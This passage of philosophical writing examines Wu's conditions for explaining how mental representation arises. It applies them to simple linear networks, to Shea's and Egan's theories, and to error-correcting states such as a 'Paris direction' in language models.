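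The solvable linear networks, in which a state and its use gradually strengthened each other, show what an answer might look like. We can describe the start of this process with numbers alone, which meets the first of Wu's conditions. Meeting the second takes more than gradual change, since a heap of sand also grows gradually without coming to represent anything. We need to know which change matters and why. If a theory like Shea's is right, the change that matters is the network's increasing reliance on a correlation to perform its task, and the equations explain why that reliance grows. If Egan is right, the equations explain why it becomes increasingly useful to describe the state as representing something.

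The third mark is harder for such a simple network to meet. Its errors change its weights during training, but a training program outside the network calculates those errors. However, Wu's requirement also seems stricter than what the theories under examination require. Shea's machine can misrepresent its position, and a bee's dance can be wrong, without anything in the machine or the hive detecting the error. Wu says the target comes from what these theories are meant to explain, but they don't generally require a system to recognise its own mistakes.

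If we do want that stronger kind of error, we can look for it in a language model. The Paris direction might become active at the word "Paris" and fade when the model reaches "Priam". That would be a correction of sorts, although "Priam" might simply suppress the direction. A state that becomes active whenever later text contradicts an earlier interpretation, and that causes the model to revise it, would be better evidence of a response to the error itself.

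Wu suggests that a system with representations should follow content even when word statistics favor a different response, and cites studies, mostly from 2023 and 2024, in which language models did badly in such cases. Wu doesn't claim to have shown that the models lack representations. Apart from their age, the results are ambiguous. A model may follow the statistics because it has no representation of the relevant facts, or because the statistics led it to misrepresent them.

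Language models are in one respect easier to explain than the first animals that represented anything, because their training text comes from people who already have thoughts about Paris, and people also choose the training objective. An explanation can rely on these people's representations without violating the non-presupposition condition, which applies only to the system making the transition. So even a complete explanation of how training gave a model its Paris direction might take human representation for granted and leave open how representation first arose in nature.
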